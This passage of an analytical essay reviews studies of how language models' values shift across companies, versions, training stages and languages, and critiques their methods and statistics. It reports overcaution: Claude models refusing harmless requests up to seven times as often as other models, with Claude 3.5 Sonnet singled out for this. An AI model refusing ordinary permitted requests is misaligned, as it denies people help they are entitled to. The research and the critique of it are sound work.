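Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, came closer to measuring priorities. A model spec is a company's description of how its models should behave. The researchers used pairs of values from the 2025 Claude list to generate more than 300,000 requests that make it hard to satisfy both values in a pair. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

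Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to scenarios. Other language models, mostly versions of Claude, scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios, and in over 70,000, some models favoured the value while others opposed it. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others, OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional depth. Claude models also refused up to seven times as often as the others.

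Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a difference between some pair is likely even if most of the models respond alike. The study's summary gives no error bars or null test. The researchers also counted the companies' favoured values only in the scenarios with the most disagreement, which makes the companies look more different than they would in ordinary requests. Three judges agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with OpenAI's spec (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

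The comparison is mainly between companies, but it includes one difference between versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests, and later Claude models refused them much less often.

### Where in training do values change?

None of these comparisons can show why two versions differ, because a new release usually changes the training data, the training methods and often the model's size. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead trained small open models and measured the values they expressed during training.

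The study used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answered each question five times at each checkpoint. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

The models first went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and most of the change happened at this stage. When Llama 3B trained on WildChat conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality rose by only 1 point and support for immigration rose by 15 points. The data sets differ in the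 same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Neither set was made to teach values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the models trained on them learned to do the same.

The next stage, *preference optimisation*, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on two widely used data sets and concluded that values hardly changed. They suggest that the two answers in a pair usually differ in style rather than values, so the model has little to learn about values from them.

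To test this, they wrote their own pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained models on the same pairs with all three algorithms, so any difference in the results comes from the algorithm and its settings. The table shows the change in support for immigration, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Standard data (UltraFeedback) | Pairs that differ in values, supportive answer preferred |
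|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which kept its values almost fixed. They moved more with a smaller penalty, so the result depends partly on the settings. DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already tended to take, but shifted it only partway toward the opposite stance when the researchers reversed the preferences. SimPO stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one.

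There is strong evidence that fine-tuning is important for these models, but the claim that standard preference data barely changes values is overstated. On climate change, the same standard data raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, not much less than the 38 points from fine-tuning. The explanation that the paired responses are similar also fits only DPO well. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with value-laden pairs than with standard ones, though the starting models may have differed.

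The researchers show 95% intervals on their training curves. With 50 questions per topic, the margin of error on a single average can reach ±14 points, so the changes of 5 to 10 points on some topics may be noise. Results can also differ between training runs. When Kaplan trained Llama twice on the same harmful answers, the model's rate of aligned answers fell by 31 points in one run and 25 in the other.

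*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that training a raw model to follow instructions changes its values. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later generations had less scattered values than earlier ones. Anthropic hopes to trace the differences on its axes to particular training decisions. If Claude resembles these small models, the fine-tuning data would be the first place to look.

### Do the methods agree?

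Models from different companies differ systematically in the trade-off scenarios. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which had models judge short moral stories, also found that providers' models differ in how heavily they weigh care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Most models give care and fairness more relative weight than people do.

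The studies found that differences between versions are common and that newer models don't always move in the same direction, but their results can't be combined into one trend. In the trade-off scenarios, later Claude models refused harmless requests less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like a decline in caution. In deployment, Opus 4.7 expressed more caution than Opus 4.6. These results are compatible, because even a single model can agree to more requests while adding more warnings to its answers. The studies also use different baselines. Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference compared with two other Claude models, but it might still be cautious compared with Grok.

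Test questions that force a choice between values measure which ones a model prioritizes, while labels on ordinary deployment conversations record only which ones it expresses. *Value Drifts* measures stances, which might change a lot while the value profile stays nearly the same. For example, a neutral answer on immigration and a supportive one could both express honesty, balance and respect.

Even when researchers measure the same behaviour, the setting can change the result. OpenAI's replays of real conversations predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better overall than assuming no change, and Kaplan's retrained Qwen model seemed unchanged until he switched off its reasoning. Using all the methods on one pair of versions would be the best way to compare them. For example, giving Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the trade-off scenarios would show whether the newer model also puts caution first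 when it has to choose.

### Language can change the ranking

Anthropic found that Claude's values vary most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and affirmed people's ideas more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most candid about its own errors in Dutch, and leaned furthest towards execution in Indonesian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different opinions of how good it is.

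That example is a prediction, not an experiment. Hindi and Russian speakers may phrase the same kind of request differently, and the controls for task and topic don't remove such differences. Anthropic's check with translated conversations tested the labeller, not Claude's answers. Having Claude answer the same opening messages in several languages would test Claude itself.

Responses in English and responses from Opus 4.7 both lean towards caution, rigour, depth and candour on the four axes, while responses in Arabic lean the opposite way on all four. If Claude gained many Arabic-speaking users, its overall profile could therefore seem to move back towards an older model, even if its profile in each language stayed the same.

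Language can also change which of two models scores higher on a political questionnaire. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French, repeating each statement four times to allow for randomness. On both the economic and the social scale, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of these pairs had nearly equal scores. The general pattern held with new translations, rewording and a different questionnaire, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts changed.

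Three of the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the problem affects comparisons between versions as well as between companies. A study only in English could show that a new version had moved left when one in French would show the opposite.

A 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found much smaller effects. It used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. Training a model on political preferences in English shifted its answers almost equally in all five languages. The languages were closely related, and the study kept only the six of fifteen models that answered consistently enough, so its results may not carry over to Hindi or Arabic.

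The safest approach is to compare versions within each language before averaging. With about 5,200 conversations for each model in each language, Anthropic could detect a gap of roughly 0.06 standard deviations between two models in any one language, if the conversations are independent. It could then check whether Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Opus 4.6 in all twenty languages or only in some.
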